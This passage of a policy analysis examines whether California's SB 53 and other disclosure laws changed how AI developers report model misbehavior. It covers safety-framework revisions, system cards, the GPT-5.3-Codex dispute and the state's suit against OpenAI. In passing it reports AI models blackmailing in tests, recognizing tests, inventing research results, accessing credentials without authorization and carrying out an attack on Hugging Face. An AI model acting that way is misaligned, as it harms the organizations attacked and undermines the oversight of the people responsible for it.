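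If Congress overrode the state laws, the effect on disclosure would depend on what replaced them. With only the June order and the September accord in place, large developers would no longer be legally required in the United States to publish frameworks and transparency reports. Most would probably continue for a while, since they published them before SB 53. But any company could legally disclose less, and candid companies would again, as in 2025, be disclosing information that their competitors could withhold.

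A federal law with the same duties as SB 53 would change less. It would apply nationwide and give companies one set of forms, but the state laws already reach nearly every large American developer. If it replaced the state laws, it would end the Illinois audits and whatever New York's new office might add. Accepting that could be reasonable in exchange for better federal enforcement and a wider definition of an incident. Congress could also set a national minimum and let states require more, which would preserve the audits but leave some duplication.

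The states have already provided for federal rules to replace some of their own. New York's office may accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own if they are at least substantially equivalent. Illinois would let a developer comply with its whole act by following federal rules, but only if those rules also require equivalent audits. In 2025, OpenAI instead asked for credit for signing a voluntary agreement. Neither the June order nor the accord would meet the Illinois test, because neither requires anything.

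These conditions don't bind Congress, which could pass a preemption law that removes them along with the rest of the state acts. American companies that sell their models in Europe would still have to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, even if no safety law required them to report those incidents to anyone in the United States.

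## Has disclosure improved since the mandates began?

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so its early effects should be starting to show. If the law has raised the standard of disclosure, the companies that used to say least about their models' faults should now say more, and the most candid companies should not have cut back. If it has only set a minimum, companies' reports should now be more alike and closer to the list in the statute, with less of the detail that some companies used to volunteer.

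By mid-November 2026, there were signs that disclosure had improved in some ways and declined in others. Meta added dozens of commitments to its safety framework, while Microsoft cut back a voluntary practice to match its legal obligations. OpenAI and Anthropic continued to publish detailed findings of misbehavior, most of which SB 53 probably did not require. It is much less clear whether the law caused any of this.

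### Where developers stood in December 2025

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides a baseline from just before the law took effect. It scores 13 AI developers on 100 indicators, each based on whether the company publishes a certain kind of information about the data and computing power behind a model, the model itself, or how people use it after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's three editions, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

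Meta's score fell by half in a year, a loss of 29 points. OpenAI lost 14 points, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. Anthropic disclosed almost everything OpenAI disclosed, and more. If SB 53 improves disclosure among the companies that disclose least, the change should be easiest to see at xAI and Meta. Anthropic's disclosure could fall further than OpenAI's if the law instead leads the most open companies to do only the minimum.

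Part of the decline comes from changes in the Index. The researchers rewrote many of the indicators and added companies, including xAI and DeepSeek. They also had to collect the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, whereas in 2024 every company submitted a report and often disclosed new facts in it. But the researchers also found that some companies had stopped publishing information they used to give, so some of the decline was real.

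Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little incentive to earn a high one. Either the candor penalty or indifference would produce the same pattern.

Most of the indicators have nothing to do with misbehavior, so a company's score is only a rough guide to how frankly it reports its models' faults. The study found that companies usually publish safety test results but often say too little about their methods for anyone else to repeat the tests. Only some let outside evaluators test a model before its release.

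### System cards before and after

The Index stops before SB 53 took effect, and the largest study of developers' documents since then leaves out system cards. A direct comparison would check whether each company's system cards from late 2025 and from 2026 have a section on misbehavior, give rates and test conditions, describe outside evaluators' work, and were published on launch day.

A rough comparison of individual cards from Anthropic and OpenAI, which no study has checked, suggests that disclosure has changed little. Anthropic began giving less detail about its best-known test before the law took effect, for scientific rather than legal reasons. Its card for Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, discussed misbehavior but withheld the full results of the blackmail scenarios because the model so often recognized the test. Anthropic's 2026 cards still cover misalignment.

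OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report in 2025, but it published a system card with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. In that card, OpenAI warns that giving the coding agent internet access can expose users to hidden instructions and leaked credentials. The change is consistent with the law having worked, but two releases are weak evidence, especially since OpenAI had already published a card for GPT-4 in 2023.

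OpenAI's later card for GPT-5.6 Sol covers invented research results and unauthorized access to credentials. A company that wanted to disclose only catastrophic risks could have left most of this out. In September 2026, OpenAI also published six reports of misbehavior and a framework for publishing more. These two companies, at least, still report more misbehavior than the law requires.

Google is a less encouraging case. SB 53 had been in force for more than four months when Gemini entered three companies' systems in May 2026, and Google did not acknowledge this until a newspaper asked in September. The law probably did not require it to tell the public. But if mandatory reporting had made Google more open about misbehavior in general, it might have been expected to disclose these incidents without being asked.

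### Changes to safety frameworks

The best evidence about Meta and xAI comes from their safety frameworks, which set out how they will assess and manage dangerous capabilities. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the frameworks of twelve developers and examined whether readers could learn what had changed in each new version from the developer's own account.

Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced each commitment from the old text to the new. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, the danger level that triggers it, what the company must then do, or how firmly the company binds itself, as when "may" replaces "will". Zhu then looked for each material change in the company's changelog or announcement.

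Zhu counts some changes as partly announced because the company named the kind of commitment that had changed but did not say how. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one danger level partly by AI progress reaching about twice its 2020–2024 rate. It later dropped both the multiple and the dates, and told readers only that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

The eight revisions that came with an account from the company contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were partly announced. Readers could not properly identify 64% of the changes under Zhu's strict measure, which counts both groups, and 30% under the lenient measure, which counts only the silent changes.

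| Revision | Newer version published | Material changes | Silent or partly announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Before 2026 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | Before 2026 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Before 2026 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 2026 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 2026 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 2026 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
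| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 2026 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

The strict rate rose from 60% before SB 53 took effect to 67% afterward, although the law requires large developers to publish their reasons for any material change to a framework. But the two figures cover different sets of companies. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both, and their rates moved in opposite directions. Their combined rate was 61% before and 63% after, so there is no sign that disclosure improved and little sign that it declined.

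The totals also leave out revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, a copy with every edit marked. Anthropic has published one for all four revisions since version 3.0. Zhu checked one of those four and found five material changes, all visible in the redline. Adding them to the total barely changes the later rate. Anthropic did not publish a redline for version 3.0 itself, which changed far more. Its account of that revision was over 14,000 words long but left 58 of the 86 material changes unannounced or only partly announced.

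Zhu also found nine cases in which a company replaced a file without giving it a new version number. In March 2025, for example, Meta edited its framework to exclude models that merely matched the most advanced ones. All nine cases date from July 2024 to August 2025. Companies may have stopped because the law now makes it risky, but nine cases over about a year are too few to tell.

Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. This figure makes the revisions look worse than they were because it excludes 173 new commitments. Counting those as improvements lowers the share to 48%. Under the strict measure, companies were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them, at 70% against 52%, but the gap almost disappears under the lenient measure.

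These figures need an independent check. Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and all the reliability tests, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes. Two more Claude models also judged what companies had announced. Their agreement with Zhu was below the level researchers normally want even for tentative conclusions, though the overall rates moved by only a few points. Anthropic's own revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes, which is another reason to have people repeat the work.

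### Evidence of a higher floor and of a minimum

Meta added 57 commitments in its 2026 revision, more than any other company in the study. Its transparency score had halved the year before, so this is the best evidence that the weakest reporters have started to say more. However, these are commitments rather than findings. In the same revision, Meta changed its rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and stated this plainly in its changelog.

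Microsoft, by contrast, reduced a voluntary practice to the legal minimum. It had promised to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months, but in February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve. SB 53 and the European code of practice both require a yearly review, and Microsoft described the change in its changelog as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". This is the clearest example of the minimum becoming the standard, though how often a company reviews a document matters less than what it reports about its models.

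xAI gave up a commitment that bears directly on misbehavior. Its framework of December 2025 allowed the company to release a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. This was a very low standard, but outsiders could check whether a model met it. In June 2026 xAI replaced the number with a general promise to apply criteria for "systemic risk", a term from European law. Readers may find the new text harder to hold the company to, even though it sounds more like regulation.

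Zhu found no account from xAI of what changed in that revision or any earlier one. The June 2026 version contained 44 material changes, and 24 of them weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. If xAI is a large frontier developer, SB 53 would require it to publish a justification for a material modification. Outside estimates put two of its models above the law's computing threshold. Zhu does not accuse xAI of breaking the law, which does not define "material modification", but the lack of an explanation deserves the attorney general's attention.

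A justification might not show what had changed, so Zhu proposes that companies list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Europe's code already calls for a changelog explaining how and why a framework changed, but a vague line can satisfy that. A redline, which marks every edit, would be easy to produce, though readers would still have to work out which edits matter.

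### Separate documents for compliance

Anthropic now keeps a legal compliance document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its main safety policy. It issued the first version on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect, and the fourth in July 2026. In the framework, Anthropic promises to publish a changelog and justifications within 30 days of a material update. This closely follows the wording of SB 53, except that Anthropic added the changelog. OpenAI has published a Frontier Governance Framework in addition to its Preparedness Framework.

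A company can keep a compliance framework separate from its voluntary policy without being evasive. A short, precise legal document is easier to enforce, and it leaves the company free to set more ambitious goals elsewhere. Anthropic also updated its compliance framework in July, changing a danger level for automated AI research to match the latest version of its voluntary policy.

The risk is that a company will move its detailed promises out of the legal document, or replace them with vaguer ones when it moves them in. In its voluntary policy, Anthropic once promised plans for security audits, which it expected to include independent validation of its risk assessments, sample checks of its controls and tests by well-known experts. Version 3.0 dropped that passage. The closest text in the compliance framework says that the company regularly tests its security controls and has them independently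 reviewed. When Anthropic explained the revision, it did not point readers from one document to the other.

Anthropic has also withdrawn the first three versions of the compliance framework from the site that hosts it. Readers can see Anthropic's list of changes but can't check it against the old texts. This is unfortunate because the framework is meant to make the company accountable.

Having two documents could also limit enforcement. If the compliance document is the framework that SB 53 requires a company to follow, the attorney general may be unable to sue the company only for breaking a promise in its voluntary policy. A false statement about catastrophic risk in either document could still violate the law.

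### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The most notable commitment that Anthropic gave up was its promise, in the first version of its policy, to pause scaling its models or delay releasing them if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. In October 2024 it replaced this with a promise to reduce risk quickly through temporary measures. Zhu found no mention of the change in the company's account of that revision. A narrower promise to pause training for security reasons remained.

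In version 3.0, published in February 2026, Anthropic dropped that promise as well. It now commits to delaying development only if it is in the lead and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable model. It can resume once it no longer believes its lead is significant. The company explained that it wanted commitments it could realistically keep by itself, and that the industry would have to deal with some risks together.

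This doesn't show that mandatory disclosure made Anthropic less frank. The pledge covered the company's conduct, not its disclosures, and Anthropic openly announced that it was dropping the pledge. The new policy schedules Risk Reports every three to six months, which could give the public more information than the previous policy did. SB 53 would have allowed the change anyway.

Anthropic's explanation shows that equal disclosure can do little about competitive pressure. A company that stops training while its rivals continue may fall behind even if they all publish equally frank reports. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar escape clause, which lets the company adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a highly capable system without comparable protections. A disclosure law makes such clauses visible but gives companies no reason to remove them.

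### California's training-data law

Another California disclosure law, AB 2013, took effect at about the same time as SB 53. It requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines what the companies posted.

OpenAI posted a short document that describes its sources in general terms, such as publicly available data and data from partners. Google posted a similarly brief statement covering services as different as Search, YouTube and Gemini, though it acknowledged that some data may be under copyright. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every item the law lists. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets and violates their freedom of speech.

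The mandate got three large companies to publish reports, but it did not make those reports comparable. The most candid company still disclosed more than its rivals. The others published fairly thin reports, which weaken the argument that mandatory reporting levels the playing field. Even Anthropic's summary, the researchers argue, was not specific enough to protect anyone's personal data or copyright.

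Shen and colleagues attribute such failures to three gaps. The information a law requires may not serve the law's purpose, it may go unverified, and readers may be unable to use it. AB 2013 has all three problems. An author who wants to know whether a company trained on a particular book needs a way to search the data, but the law requires companies to disclose only whether the data include copyrighted material. Before passing the bill, lawmakers reduced the requirement from "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary".

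Senators have compared system cards to nutrition labels. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random checks, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. A standard format makes reports easier to compare, but readers can't rely on the comparison if nobody tests the claims.

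SB 53 has better enforcement than AB 2013, which names no agency to enforce it and will probably depend on California's general unfair competition law. That law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, according to Shen and colleagues, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million and expressly makes the attorney general responsible for enforcement. Developers also have less reason to fear copyright claims when they describe a safety test than when they list their training data. Transparency reports may therefore not be as thin as the data summaries, but both laws let companies decide how much detail to give.

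### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI had failed to follow its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

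OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said this was the first model to reach the company's "high" level of cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

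OpenAI denied breaking the law. It argued that its framework requires these safeguards only for a model that also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the system card. The company had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, but said it had no definitive way to measure it.

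The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work, and that the company should have clarified its rules before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets".

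OpenAI may have been right about what it originally meant, but clarifying a safety rule in the same document that announces a model's release looks too convenient. A company that does this can settle every doubtful case in its own favor. The accusation remains unproven, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The model may also have been too small for SB 53 to cover, since an outside list of models above the computing threshold, compiled in May 2026, did not include it.

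Critics raised a similar question in July, after the attack on Hugging Face. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the models appeared to meet OpenAI's definition of "critical" cybersecurity risk, a level that requires further safeguards before development can continue. Johnston agreed.

The accusations against OpenAI show that SB 53 has given outsiders a new way to hold a company to its promises. They could compare OpenAI's framework with its public statements and accuse it of breaking the law, rather than only of failing to keep its word. But OpenAI was open to these accusations because it had published specific danger levels and safeguards, then reported that a model had reached one of those levels. Critics would have had much less basis for accusing a company with a vaguer framework.

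Outsiders also can't check the judgment about autonomy that OpenAI's defense depends on. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Much as the group expected, a watchdog started the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex and a journalist brought it to the public. Illinois's audits should help with verification from 2028.

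### The attorney general and OpenAI

California has started building the capacity to investigate AI companies. In February 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office was "beefing up" its expertise through an AI oversight program, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). In August he announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

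At the end of September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena and said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta told an industry conference that his team was looking "very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson said the company looked forward to giving his office information and had strengthened its safeguards, notified affected organizations and published its findings (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

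California sued OpenAI on 16 November. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Attorney General Bonta's office accuses the company of having "misled and endangered the public" by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit alleges a public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta called the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

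A court could decide those claims without settling what SB 53 requires, so developers might learn much about their responsibility for a badly run test but nothing about how much detail a transparency report needs or when deception becomes a reportable incident. The penalties may also work differently. If the business-practice claim falls under the unfair competition law, which caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, the total will depend heavily on how many violations the court counts.

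The suit seems mainly to punish OpenAI for its conduct rather than for disclosing it. Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement, so the state would probably have learned of the attack even if OpenAI had published nothing. But other companies may notice that OpenAI published its findings, called the attack a "warning shot" and was still sued. Their lawyers may advise them to publish less, although a company that conceals an attack risks a worse lawsuit later.

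### Why the effect of the law is hard to isolate

The law has been in force for less than a year, which is long enough for a company to rewrite a framework but not for researchers to compare many generations of system cards. Even the comparison of framework revisions covers only three documents from before the law and five from after.

Europe's duties for large models took effect in August 2025, at nearly the same time as California's SB 53, and apply to many of the same companies. Microsoft did not specify which regulatory obligations had led it to review its framework less often. Anthropic's compliance framework includes danger levels for harmful manipulation, which Europe's code covers but SB 53's list of catastrophic risks does not. If the same document serves both sets of rules, it cannot be attributed to California's law alone.

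The models have also changed. An AI agent that works for hours with access to a company's systems can misbehave in more ways than a chatbot, so developers may have more to report. In a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi et al. expect incidents to become more frequent and more serious as models improve. The number of reported problems could therefore rise even if developers disclosed a smaller share of them.

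Much of what the public learned in 2026 came from a chain of events that had little to do with the law. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to search its records, and OpenAI's own search turned up the intrusion in Australia. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The attack is the simpler explanation for why the companies published these findings, though legal pressure may have encouraged them.

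Ziosi and her colleagues suggest another way to judge SB 53. They describe it as an attempt to give policymakers better evidence by trusting companies to manage risks and disclose what they find, while the government verifies their claims. By that standard, the law could succeed without making system cards any longer if state officials learned more from confidential reports. But Bauer-Kahan has questioned whether the state would learn as much from those reports as from the companies' voluntary accounts. Ziosi and her colleagues also say California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

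To see the law's effect more clearly, researchers could compare findings that SB 53 requires developers to report with findings that it doesn't. If companies began to describe their tests for loss of control in more detail but said no more about models that invent research results, that would suggest the law was the cause. If both kinds of reporting improved, a change in the industry or in the models would be a more likely cause. Researchers could also compare large frontier developers with smaller ones, because only the large ones must summarize their risk assessments.

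The first annual report from Cal OES, due from January 2027, will add some official evidence. Cal OES will anonymize it, however, so readers may not be able to tell whether the companies that used to report least have improved. If the report lists no incidents, readers won't know whether none qualified, developers failed to look for them, or developers chose not to report any.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general write new rules in response to such gaps, but the final version instead has the state's Department of Technology make recommendations to the Legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.
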